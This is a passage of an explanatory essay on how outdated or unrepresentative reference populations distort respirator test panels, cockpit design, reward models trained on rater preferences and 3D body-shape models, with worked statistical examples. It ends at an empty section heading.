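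To correct the proportions, the researchers weighted each person by their group's share of the census divided by its share of the sample. White men aged 18–29 were 16.2% of the men in the census and 10.7% of the men in the sample, so each counted as about 1.5 people. White women over 45 counted as 2.4 people each, and Black women of the same age as 0.18. The 24 young men in the "Other" category represented more than 1.9 million. Weighting corrected their share of the total, but 24 men are still a poor sample of so many. The researchers used census figures for the whole population, including people who never wear a respirator, because they had no statistics on those who do.

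The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the survey at NIOSH's request and found a fault in the weights. The researchers had calculated them separately for men and women, so the weighted data were still 64% male, like the sample. The case for a new panel holds after a correction, though the reviewers doubted whether it would. The correction multiplies all the men's weights by one number and all the women's by another, so the exclusion rate within each sex stays the same. With the census proportions of men and women, the overall rate drops from 15.3% to about 13.8%.

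NIOSH's new grid also has ten cells, but it covers faces 98.5 to 138.5 mm long and 120.5 to 158.5 mm wide. The researchers again began with two standard deviations on either side of the mean, then moved the boundaries to include at least 95% of people. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the grid includes 96.7% of male and 98.7% of female workers. It also includes 98% of the CAESAR civilians, a more convincing result because the grid was not designed around them.

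That coverage concerns only two measurements, face length and face width. The researchers made another panel using ten, including the width and protrusion of the nose. With it, they classed 182 of the 3,994 people with complete data as having unusual faces, and 124 of those were inside the simpler grid. A person inside that grid can still have a nose that no mask on the market fits.

### Does a new panel change which masks pass?

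The Institute of Medicine considered the new panel an improvement but criticized the survey's sampling. Anthrotech had recruited people at 41 workplaces in eight states, usually with the help of a single contact at each. The reviewers could not tell how these contacts had chosen workers. Managers might have sent workers who were comfortable in their masks, or workers might have volunteered because theirs leaked. No one had defined whether the survey was meant to describe people who wore respirators, people who should wear them or the whole workforce.

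The reviewers also objected that the new grid included larger faces at the expense of small ones, which they thought were still common in the workforce. The survey makes this objection seem unlikely to be right, because only 1.3% of the women in it fell outside the new grid for any reason. The reviewers could still be right if the survey missed people with small faces. It measured only 220 women in its "Other" category, which included most of the world's peoples, and these women had the shortest faces on average.

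A more fundamental problem was that Anthrotech had measured faces without testing whether masks fitted them. In earlier research, several groups had found that nose dimensions helped predict fit, while one had found no relationship between fit and any of ten facial measurements. If face length and width have little to do with leaks, bad masks can pass even when the test panel represents the workforce perfectly on both measurements.

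In *Future Directions*, the final chapter of the National Academies' assessment, the reviewers proposed trying the same respirators on the old panel and the new one. If both panels identified the same people with a poor fit, the new panel would be "more of an intellectual exercise than a practical improvement". If the new panel identified more such people, manufacturers would have to redesign their masks.

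Any such difference is hard to see in ordinary certification because the panels are small. At the time, NIOSH let a one-size mask fail on up to two of the 25 people. If each member were an independent draw from the workforce, a mask that fitted only 85% of workers would pass about a quarter of the time, and one that fitted 95% would fail about one time in eight. Banana oil adds more noise because some people are better at smelling it than others. NIOSH also found its test subjects among a small group of volunteers who lived near its Pittsburgh laboratory, so even a perfect grid would have been filled with local people.

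NIOSH took twelve years after the review to switch panels. According to its notice to manufacturers, NIOSH (2019), new approvals of half-masks and full-face masks have required the new panel since 1 February 2019, now with 18 people instead of 25. Masks that had passed on the old panel kept their approval. NIOSH would also test a mask on the old panel if it failed on the new one, but only if the manufacturer had applied by the end of 2019 to extend an old approval and the extension required new tests on people. This suggests that NIOSH expected some masks to pass on one panel and fail on the other, though the notice gives no estimate of how many.

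The Air Force measurements were five or six years old when Los Alamos used them. The replacement's measurements were 16 years old when NIOSH adopted it for certification. They are now 23 years old and are weighted using a census taken 26 years ago. The National Academies had recommended more frequent updates because the workforce was changing fast. By their figures, Hispanic workers had become a third of the construction trade, a 50% increase in five years. The Academies also suggested retesting approved masks periodically, since approvals did not expire under the existing rules.

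### Cockpits and the pilots of 1967

Aircraft designers also used the male half of the Los Alamos data, the 1967 survey of flyers. On 4 August 2020 the Air Force told its programme managers to stop designing cockpits and flight equipment around it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *New acquisition guidance leverages diverse talent pool for competitive edge*, the 1967 study excluded 44% of American women unless they obtained a waiver, including 74% of African American, 72% of Latino and 61% of Asian American women. Only 8.9% of women fitted the F-15 fighter.

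The official 44% is almost certainly the share of young women who were too short for a height rule, while the 8.9% is the share who could fit one particular aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the same percentages for the three minority groups, but as shares of women no taller than 64 inches. The corresponding figure for all American women aged 20–29 is 43.5%, against 3.7% of men under that height. Defense News' *To get more female pilots, the Air Force is changing the way* (2020) reports that the Air Force had already dropped the height rule as an initial requirement by the time of the new guidance, though the rule still applied to some aircraft.

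The announcement also overstates how much the Air Force relied on the 1967 survey. According to Choi and colleagues, its designers had used substitutes since the early 1990s. For a new training aircraft, they selected soldiers from a 1988 Army survey to resemble aircrew, and for the F-35 fighter they used civilians from CAESAR. This seems to have worked, since the F-35 can accommodate 97% of women, according to Lieutenant Colonel Jessica Ruttenber, a pilot who campaigned for the new guidance. But fighter pilots train on the much older T-38, which accommodates 41% of women. Ruttenber told Defense News that a woman who fits the F-35 may never fly it because she cannot get through training.

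The 2011 survey was meant to replace an old survey of aircrew with measurements of current aircrew, but only 60 of its 700 volunteers were women. In *A Statistical Matching Procedure To Increase Diversity*, Mullenger and Zehner therefore assembled a database of 913 Army and Marine women whose height, weight and background matched those of the Air Force's female aircrew.

But the new database was matched to aircrew who had already been screened by the height rule. Candidates had to be between 64 and 77 inches tall, and only about 10% of female aircrew were outside the required size range. Female aircrew averaged 66.1 inches, against 64.6 for other women in the Air Force. A cockpit designed around the new database would suit women who were tall enough for the old cockpits, even though all the measurements were recent. A product's current users are a poor reference population for the next version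 if the existing specification determined who could use it.

The 2020 guidance avoids this by having designers accommodate the central 95% of the population the Air Force can recruit from. Until a new survey is ready, they must use eight sample bodies drawn from national health data, including people with short limbs or long torsos. The guidance alone does not change existing aircraft. By Ruttenber's figures, the C-130 and C-17 transports exclude a third of women, and modifying an old aircraft requires money and a workable design.

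The Air Force chose to examine the jobs of enlisted aircrew as well as their body measurements. MilitarySpot describes a study of 32 aircraft, planned to finish by autumn 2022, that would set requirements for each crew position. Most enlisted aviators move around the aircraft and never need to reach the cockpit controls, so the Air Force had been needlessly turning people away under a rule based on pilots' bodies.

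### From coverage to harm

Ruttenber's career shows that a person outside the specified range can still do the job. In 2005 the Air Force removed her from pilot training because she was a fraction of an inch too short. She drove from base to base so staff could measure her in different cockpits, then flew the KC-135 tanker.

People whose measurements fall inside a range can also get masks that fit badly. The National Academies cite research in which choosing a respirator by size alone produced a poor fit 30 to 40% of the time. American employers must therefore test the fit on each worker. A worker whose mask leaks can try another, which limits the harm an unrepresentative panel can do. In a study of car body repair shops, 92% of workers had a half-mask that fitted after two tries. But that protection depends on an employer doing the test, and nearly a third of construction workers were self-employed.

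Disposable filtering masks were a bigger gap. NIOSH did not test them on a panel at all, and experts told the reviewers that some brands fitted only a small proportion of faces. The 2019 switch left these masks out too. *A New Standard for Respirator Fit*, by Coffey, Miller and Szalajda, describes a voluntary standard published in 2020 that tests their fit on people chosen with the new grid.

The 2003 survey found that 15.3% of workers had a combination of face length and width that was missing from the old Los Alamos panel, but many of them may have had masks that sealed well. The survey doesn't include leak rates for workers inside and outside the panel's grid, or records of what they breathed, and both would be needed to estimate the harm from the panel.

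The height rule harmed women more directly, because the Air Force turned them away for being outside the range. But the 44% refers to young women in general, few of whom wanted to fly. It does not measure how many women the rule kept from becoming pilots, including those who read it and never applied.

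## Why tests on old records miss a change of population

A respirator that passed the old certification test had fitted people whose faces resembled those of Air Force personnel in the late 1960s. Developers test learned systems in much the same way when they check a model on *held-out* records, which were kept out of training. This is a good way to detect whether a model has memorised its training records, but it cannot detect a change of population, because the held-out records come from the old population too.

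### What training minimises

Let x be all the information the model has about one case, such as an X-ray, a loan application, or a request together with two possible answers. Let y be the correct answer for that case and f(x) the model's guess. The *loss* ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the guess is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one.

P_old(x, y) is the probability that a random case from the reference population is x and has the correct answer y. The developer would like the model with the lowest expected loss over that population:

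R_old(f) = E_old[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

E_old is the average over all pairs of case and answer, weighted by their probabilities under P_old. Nobody can observe the whole population, so the training program minimises the average loss over the training records, and the developer estimates R_old from the held-out records. But the people who use the model belong to the served population, which has its own probabilities, P_new(x, y). Their average loss is R_new(f), and no step of training or testing involves P_new.

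Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for a test score to estimate expected loss well. The test records must be independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and sufficiently numerous. A developer can meet all three and still learn only about R_old. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspects that training data misrepresent future cases more often than not. He quotes the credit-scoring expert Hoadley's remark that a test sample should represent the future but is usually "a random sample of the current population". The sample may not even be current, because a bank that makes two-year loans has to wait two years to learn how they all turned out.

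### What can change

The probability of a case and its answer is a product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each case x is, and P(y|x) is how often each answer y is right for a given case x.

The people a model is used on can change while the right answer for each case stays the same. Hatherley imagines a celebrity falling ill with a rare condition, after which many more people ask doctors to check them for it. If people with the same symptoms are as likely to have the condition as before, only P(x), the distribution of inputs, has changed. Researchers call this *covariate shift*. The model may still do worse, because its training data may have included few examples of the cases that are now common.

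The right answer for a given case can also change, which researchers call *concept shift*. For example, a positive result on the screening test described earlier was much less likely to be correct where the disease was rare.

Finally, people can change what a label means. Lenders often count customers as in default once they are three months behind, and Hand points out that four months might be more useful in a different economy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers fall three months behind and 60 of those reach four. If the lender changes the definition from three months to four, the default rate drops from 10% to 6%, although no borrower has done anything differently.

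*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies a moved threshold as a change in P(y|x). A change of population needs a very different repair, so the two should be kept separate. A lender who recorded how many months each borrower fell behind can relabel the old records without finding any new borrowers. A lender who kept only "default" or "no default" cannot tell which 40 of the 100 to reclassify, and according to Hand the underlying numbers have often been lost. T-scores are harder to classify, because a new reference population changes their meaning while the cut-off stays the same.

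### What new cases reveal without their answers

After release, a developer usually has plenty of new cases but few correct answers for them. The new cases are enough to estimate P_new(x) and notice a change in who appears. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that these cases alone are not enough to work out the model's accuracy. The developer must also assume enough about the change to leave only one possible P_new(y|x).

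In an invented clinic, a program calls every patient with a cough sick and everyone else healthy. In the old records, 600 of 1,000 patients cough, and later 700 of 1,000 do. The clinic may have begun to admit more people who cough, who are as likely to be sick as coughing patients were before. Or there may be an outbreak, in which more people are sick but sick and healthy people each cough as often as before.

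| Per 1,000 patients | Old records | More coughing patients admitted | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with a cough | 400 | 467 | 600 |
| Healthy, with a cough | 200 | 233 | 100 |
| Sick, without a cough | 100 | 75 | 150 |
| Healthy, without a cough | 300 | 225 | 150 |
| Program's mistakes | 300 | 308 | 250 |

The program gets slightly worse under one explanation and clearly better under the other. Someone who looks only at the coughs sees 700 in both cases and cannot tell which explanation is right.

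Methods that rely on assumptions can work well in practice. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. It then uses the share of new cases above the same threshold as its estimate of the model's accuracy on them. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues stress that the method must fail on some kinds of change, and it would fail on the one described next.

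### Two groups of raters

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between a short and a long answer to the same request. In the old preference data, 80% of the raters belong to group A, who prefer the short answer 70% of the time. The other 20% belong to group B, who prefer it only 20% of the time. The pooled preference for short answers is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

The assistant's users are now 40% group A and 60% group B, so among them the figure is

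0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If d is the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one, then

P(short preferred) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the loss that developers minimise to fit such a model. With two answers and a pooled preference p for the short one, the average loss per comparison is

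L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For the old raters, d = ln(0.60/0.40) = +0.405, so the short answer gets the higher reward. For the current users, d = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405, so the long answer should get the higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that only the difference between the rewards matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

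Nobody in this example has changed their mind. If a is the share of group A, the pooled preference is 0.2 + 0.5a, so the ranking reverses when a falls below 60%. Balancing the sample would not have been neutral either, because equal numbers from A and B would have given a pooled preference of 0.45 and put long answers first even when 80% of users belonged to group A.

The developer has difficulty because the reward model receives the request and the answers but not the rater's group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing influence *hidden context*. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention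 it less. This benefits the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the grant much more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with more than two answers and unlimited data, the reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others in the mixture of people who did the rating. Collecting more ratings from the same mixture of people therefore cannot correct the mixture.

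*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes how data can shift when the records leave out a variable, here the rater's group. Even if the relationship between cases (x) and answers (y) stays fixed within each group, a change in the groups' shares can change P(x), P(y|x) or both in the data the developer sees. In one of the paper's simulations, y rose with x in every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that y fell as x rose. Several methods designed to cope with new settings made a similar mistake.

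If the developer had recorded the groups, the same event would have counted as a change in who appears, because the preferences within each group stayed the same. The kind of change a developer faces therefore depends partly on which columns are in the file. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that simplifying the inputs can destroy the property that makes covariate shift manageable, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the many changes in P(y|x) in tabular data about people to missing variables. A company that deletes age from its records to protect privacy could become unable to detect a change it would otherwise have noticed.

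Some evidence suggests that real labels reverse when the raters change. In simulations for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 17 prompts when the researchers kept only the most consistent raters, and for 11 when they kept only the least consistent. Those pools differed in consistency rather than in age or background, so the result does not show how often a demographic change would reverse a verdict. Even an unchanged panel can give different labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats a rater's state during the work as another hidden influence that the reward model averages over.

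### From a small gap to a large one

A small difference in reward can have a large effect once the developer trains the assistant to seek reward. A difference of 0.405 corresponds to a 60–40 split. Under the formula given earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward). If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of a short one become 1.5 to the power β. It then gives short answers 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. At β = 10, users hardly ever get a long answer, even though most of them would prefer one.

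Halpern and colleagues note that training can magnify small errors in a reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward predicts people's choices well in the preference data, but training on it lowers the share of answers that users accept. This happens because the reward partly depends on a feature that went with good answers in the old data but no longer does. Brevity is such a feature here.

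### What the held-out test measures

The developer sets aside 1,000 of the old comparisons and tests the reward model on them. The model ranks the short answer first every time, which matches 60% of the raters' choices. No model could score higher without information about the groups. It is also perfectly calibrated, because it predicts a 60% chance that a rater will prefer the short answer and 60% of them do. Among current users it would match 40% of choices, which is worse than random guessing.

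A larger test makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. These are the usual 95% margins of error for a share of 60%:

| Old comparisons in the test | Measured agreement | Agreement among current users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% ± 9.6 points | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% ± 3.0 points | 40% |
| 100,000 | 60% ± 0.3 points | 40% |

The margin accounts only for chance in which old comparisons were included in the test. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which two descriptions fit every observation so far but disagree about the next one. "People prefer short answers" and "the people on our panel prefer short answers" fit all 100,000 comparisons equally well. Reynolds writes that collecting more observations under the same rule may not help to decide between such descriptions.

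A second test set helps only if its data come from different people. *Measuring what Matters* found that benchmark makers often reuse existing data. Two benchmarks built from the same old records will tend to agree, and a developer could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Garg and colleagues' method does not give a warning either. If both groups send the same kinds of request, the reward model's confidence is the same on the new cases as on the old ones, so the method predicts the old accuracy. If group B asks about different things, the developer will notice that the requests have changed, but not that preferences about length have reversed.

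### Is this ordinary distribution shift?

Mathematically, this problem is a form of distribution shift, which textbooks have covered for years, and the two-group example is a case of concept shift. But most of the research concerns something easier. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says the most widely studied kind may be covariate shift, which assumes that P(y|x) does not change. Its example is a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The model may fail, but a cartoon cat is still a cat, so anyone can label a few hundred cartoons and measure the failure.

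Suppose the developer of the assistant tries the same thing, collecting 10,000 requests from today's users and sending them to the old panel for rating. The reward model still scores 60%. The old population supplied both the training data and the standard for judging the result, so updating the requests does not correct the fault.

A test that inherits the standard can even rank models in the wrong order. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a new version of ImageNet that researchers collected by the original procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same, so the old test was still a good way to choose between them. In the two-group example, however, a rival reward model that always puts the long answer first would score 40% on the old test and 60% with current users, so a developer who chose by the old test would pick the worse model.

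The specialist's reply is strongest where events determine the correct answer. A borrower repays or doesn't, whatever the lender expected, so a lender who waits will get new correct answers and can treat the problem as ordinary distribution shift. The reply is much weaker for preferences, size tables and cut-offs, where people decided what would count as correct.

Recorded outcomes can also be an unsafe standard. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86. Another model, trained on the same records, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because doctors had given them more intensive care. The labels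 were accurate, but doctors needed to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, so a hospital that followed the second model might have sent asthmatic patients home.

Tal criticises the common view that a model is accurate if its predictions match reliable labels from a representative sample. The pneumonia case also suggests that outcomes can become outdated even when the patients stay the same, because records of deaths depend on how hospitals treated people at the time.

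Measurement researchers distinguish *reliability*, whether a measurement gives stable results over time, from *validity*, whether it measures what its users take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to language models that grade other models. The old panel could be reliable, giving 60% every year, and still be an invalid measure of what current users want. Reynolds adds that separately sound findings do not automatically combine into a sound conclusion. A developer may have good evidence that the reward model predicts the raters' choices and that the assistant earns high rewards. To conclude that users like the assistant's answers, the developer also needs evidence that the users resemble the raters.

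### A wrong specification or a wrong lesson

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *goal misspecification* as people giving the system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for what they intended, and *goal misgeneralisation* as the system drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play a simple computer game. The program earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but protected it from monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this, with no change to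 the scoring.

More old data would not fix the reward model, which has learned its raters' preferences correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a specification underspecified if several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data. The old comparisons could be seen as ambiguous in this way, since "please the raters" and "please the users" both fit them. One way to tell whether the specification itself is wrong is to apply it to a new case. In a game without monsters, the scoring still rewards apples and not shields, as it should, so the fault is in the program. If the old panel rated answers to a current user's request, it would still favour the short one, so the fault is in the specification.

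Real cases can combine the two faults. Suppose group B writes its requests in another language. A reward model could then learn both groups' preferences from the old data. If it failed because group B supplied too few examples, more old data would help.

### When the mismatch is harmless

A change of population does little damage if x contains everything that bears on the answer and the model is flexible enough to capture the true relationship. Hand shows that a rule which estimates P(y|x) directly will then carry over from one clinic to another, even if the clinics select very different patients. He thinks only a brave person would claim that both conditions hold.

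The mismatch is also harmless for the ranking if the groups agree on it. If group B preferred short answers 60% of the time instead of 20%, every mixture of A and B would prefer them between 60% and 70% of the time. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves more generally that if one option beats another in every hidden context, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled data ranks them the same way. The proof assumes that the model can give each option any score. Practical reward models use one set of numbers to score everything, and Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that some such models can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees. The theorem does not show that this is common.

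A small change in the mixture of groups that disagree may leave the ranking unchanged. If group A fell from 80% of users to 65%, 52.5% of choices would still favour short answers, but the correct reward difference would shrink from 0.405 to 0.100. At β = 10, an assistant trained on the new figure would give short answers 73% of the time instead of 98%. A developer who checked only the ranking would miss this change in behaviour.

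A developer cannot tell from the pooled figure which of these situations applies. A 60% preference for the short answer could come from groups A and B, or from people who each choose it 60% of the time, in which case a change in the mixture would not matter. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions. If everyone were alike and chose independently each time, 36% of raters would pick the short answer twice, compared with 40% for groups A and B.

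## Experiments with body-shape models and an old census extract

To find out how a reference population affects a learned system, an experimenter would change the people in the records and keep everything else the same. Researchers have come close to this with programs that model the shape of the human body and programs that predict people's incomes from census records. The body-shape programs learn from the same sort of survey that dress sizes and respirator panels are based on.

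### How SMPL builds a body

*SMPL* (Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) introduced a computer model of the human body that works with ordinary animation software. Other researchers use the model to estimate people's shape and posture from photographs, and *STAR* (Osman, Bolkart and Black, 2020) lists clothing and health care among SMPL's uses. SMPL represents the surface of a body by 6,890 points with three coordinates each, so a single body is a list of 20,670 numbers.

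To make a new body, the program starts from an average one and adds weighted *components*:

body = average + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + βₙSₙ

Each component S is a fixed pattern of shifts in all the points, and its weight β sets how far they shift. A separate step bends the joints. Loper and colleagues derived the components from body scans by principal component analysis. The first component is the pattern along which the scanned people differed most, the second accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Osman and colleagues built a model with the same formula and found that its second component closely follows body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. There can be up to 300 components, but most researchers use only the first ten.

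A model like this can only recombine differences that existed among the people scanned. Suppose a survey covers people with hips of 90, 100 and 110 cm, whose waists are 70, 80 and 90 cm respectively. One component describes them all, because hips and waist always increase by the same amount. For a customer whose hips and waist are both 100 cm, the closest body the model can make has 110 cm hips and a 90 cm waist, so each measurement is wrong by 10 cm. Extra components would not help, since the people surveyed did not vary in any other way. The 1995 dress-size table had the same weakness, because the waist was exactly 8 inches smaller than the bust in every size.

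### Whom CAESAR measured

SMPL's shape components come from CAESAR, a civilian survey that the F-35's designers also used. According to Robinette, Blackwell and colleagues (2002), in *Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR) Final Report, Volume I*, the US Air Force ran the survey with help from a Dutch research organisation and a group of companies. It covered three countries chosen to represent NATO: the United States, which had the largest and most diverse population, the Netherlands, which had the tallest, and Italy, which had one of the shortest.

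The survey measured 4,431 volunteers, almost all aged 18 to 65. Twelve North American sites, one of them in Canada, supplied 2,375 of them, one Dutch site supplied 1,255, and one Italian site supplied 801. The survey's report covers December 1997 to June 2002, and Nextgov's *Air Force's CAESAR finds the perfect fit* (August 1998) reported that the Air Force had begun the project. The measurements are therefore about 25 years old.

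The surveyors wanted equal numbers from every combination of sex, age band and ethnic group. They assumed that heights within a group have a standard deviation of 70 mm, and they wanted to know each group's average height to within 10 mm with 95% confidence. That requires

(1.96 × 70 / 10)² ≈ 188 people per group

In North America they reached 188 only in the white groups. They measured 394 white women aged 45 to 65 but only 25 Black men of that age, and 77% of the North American sample was white. The Italian sample was unbalanced by age, with more than 60% under 30.

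Robinette and colleagues warn that the overall averages do not describe any country unless someone reweights the data. Harrison and Robinette (2002) did this for the United States in *CAESAR*. They divided people into 90 groups by sex, age, race, height and weight, and matched the groups' shares to an American health survey and the 1990 census.

These weights probably explain why *STAR* describes CAESAR's bodies as "distributed according to the US population in 1990". That description fits Harrison and Robinette's statistics but not the scans. By Osman and colleagues' count, SMPL learned from 1,700 men and 2,107 women. CAESAR had only 2,375 North Americans, so at least 1,432 of these 3,807 people (38%) must have been Dutch or Italian. Anyone who relied on the description would be wrong about where and when the people were measured.

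The CAESAR surveyors released each person's scans along with age, sex, race, site and date, because they knew that designers often need data on a subset of the people or a measurement that no one has tabulated. A developer can therefore reweight CAESAR, which is impossible with O'Brien and Shelton's summary statistics.

### Training on a second survey

To test whether CAESAR captured enough of the variation in body shape, Osman and colleagues learned one set of shape components from it and another from SizeUSA, the American survey of 2003. They then measured how much of the variation in the other survey each set could reproduce, and found that neither set was sufficient.

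They then trained SMPL and their own model, STAR, first on CAESAR alone and then on both surveys. They fitted the trained models to 570 scans of 206 people who were in neither survey. Both models fit these scans more closely after training on both surveys. Because each model's design stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the added scans.

It is less clear why those scans helped. Adding SizeUSA more than tripled the number of bodies, so some of the gain could have come simply from having more people. A fairer test would have replaced some of the CAESAR scans with an equal number from SizeUSA. The surveys also differed in ways unrelated to the people scanned. In CAESAR, every woman wore the same type of sports bra, which affected the shape of the chest, and the SizeUSA scans were of lower quality.

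The survey's age is an unlikely explanation, because the surveys were only a few years apart and people's bodies cannot have changed much between them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail on people outside its survey, but it provides very little evidence of what happens as a survey gets older. Osman and colleagues complain that CAESAR does not represent the world's population, but adding SizeUSA could not have fixed that, because it was a survey of Americans.

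Even the number of people in the second survey is uncertain. Osman and colleagues' copy of the SizeUSA data has 2,845 men and over 6,400 women, while the published totals were 3,691 men and 6,310 women. Deleting bad scans could explain why their copy has fewer men, but not why it has more women.

### A body model made by artists

Brégier, Fiche and colleagues (2025) make the latest version of this criticism in *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body*. They generated random bodies from SMPL-X, a version of SMPL with a movable face and hands. The bodies averaged 172 cm in height and 25.5 in BMI, which the researchers call rather tall and overweight by global standards.

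These numbers appear to come from the survey itself. The averages that Robinette and colleagues give for the three samples combine to a height of about 171 cm and a BMI of just under 26, so the random bodies resemble typical CAESAR volunteers. SMPL-X had learned its reference population accurately, and testing it on more people from the same survey would have revealed no problem.

For the global comparison, Brégier and colleagues use estimates for 19-year-olds in 2019, when girls averaged 158.6 cm and boys 170.8 cm. The random bodies are about 7 cm taller than the midpoint of those figures. But SMPL-X describes adults of all ages, and older adults tend to be shorter. In CAESAR, men of Dutch parentage averaged 184 cm under 30 and 179 cm from 45 to 65. If other countries are similar, comparing SMPL-X with 19-year-olds understates how much taller its bodies are than the world's adults.

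The same comparison would err in the other direction for weight. Women of Dutch parentage weighed 69 kg on average in the youngest group and 78.5 kg in the oldest, although the older women were shorter. Brégier and colleagues give no worldwide BMI figure, so their claim that the bodies are too heavy has less support than their claim about height.

Their alternative, Anny, uses MakeHuman instead of scans. MakeHuman is a free program whose artists have sculpted 1,136 prototype shapes for different combinations of age, sex, weight, muscle and other traits. A user sets each trait to a value between 0 and 1, and Anny blends the nearest prototypes. On the age scale, for example, the "child" shape is at 1/3 and the "young" shape is at 2/3, so a setting of 0.5 gives an equal mixture of the two.

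To generate a realistic population, Brégier and colleagues adjusted how often each setting occurs until the averages and spreads of height and BMI matched the World Health Organization's child growth standards. This ties children's height and BMI to real measurements, though the standards are a norm for growth rather than a survey of everyone. The match is a much weaker check on adults, and it doesn't show whether bodies carry their weight in the right places, because people with the same height and BMI can have very different shapes. Those shapes still come from the artists, and Brégier and colleagues warn that the settings reflect "preconceptions of artists" and encode stereotypes.

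Avoiding scans made Anny somewhat less accurate on adults. When the researchers fitted both models to scans of 200 men and women, Anny was off by 2.5 mm on average and SMPL-X by 1.9 mm. SMPL-X also reproduced the skin folds of heavy people better. Anny did better on three scans of children, with an error of 2.0 mm against 3.2 mm, but three scans are far too few to establish which model is more accurate on children.

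Another test used 8,000 random bodies from each model. Anny could reproduce SMPL-X's bodies with an average error of 3.2 mm, compared with 5.0 mm when a version of SMPL-X extended to children was used to reproduce Anny's. Brégier and colleagues take this as a sign that Anny covers more kinds of body. It may, but Anny can also produce people 2.4 metres tall, and being unable to reproduce such rare bodies is only a minor fault.

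### Children in the model and children in the pictures

Errors of a few millimetres matter less to most users than whether a program can recognise their body in a photograph at all. Brégier and colleagues trained such a program in several ways and tested it on AGORA, a collection of artificial images of adults and children. The errors below are the average distance, in millimetres, between points on the true body and on the program's estimate:

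| Training images | Body model | Error, everyone | Error, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDLAM (no children) | SMPL-X | 140.8 | 186.0 |
| BEDLAM (no children) | Anny | 136.7 | 175.6 |
| Anny-One (all ages) | Anny | 118.5 | 113.9 |
| AGORA (adults and children) | SMPL-X | 89.7 | 99.5 |
| AGORA (adults and children) | Anny | 85.7 | 79.0 |

BEDLAM and Anny-One are also artificial. With BEDLAM's images, replacing SMPL-X with Anny reduced the error on children by only 6%. Anny can represent a child, but the program had not been trained on images of any. Switching to the Anny-One images reduced the error on children by a further 35%, compared with 13% for everyone. The new images also had different rooms, clothes and camera angles, but those changes should have helped about as much with adults as with children, so the presence of children probably accounts for much of the difference.

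Once the training images included children, the choice of body model mattered more. In the AGORA rows, replacing SMPL-X with Anny cut the error on children by 21%. The body model and the images each have their own reference population, so a developer who updates only one can get very little benefit.

Tests on adults would have missed nearly all of this. On three standard sets of real recordings without children, a program trained with Anny located joints about as accurately as its earlier version. On CMU-Toddler, which has real recordings of adults and small children together, the error fell from 153.6 to 102.1 mm. AGORA includes children, but its official validation set, which developers use to check their models, did not, so Brégier and colleagues had to divide the images differently for their comparison.

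### Resampling towards heavier bodies

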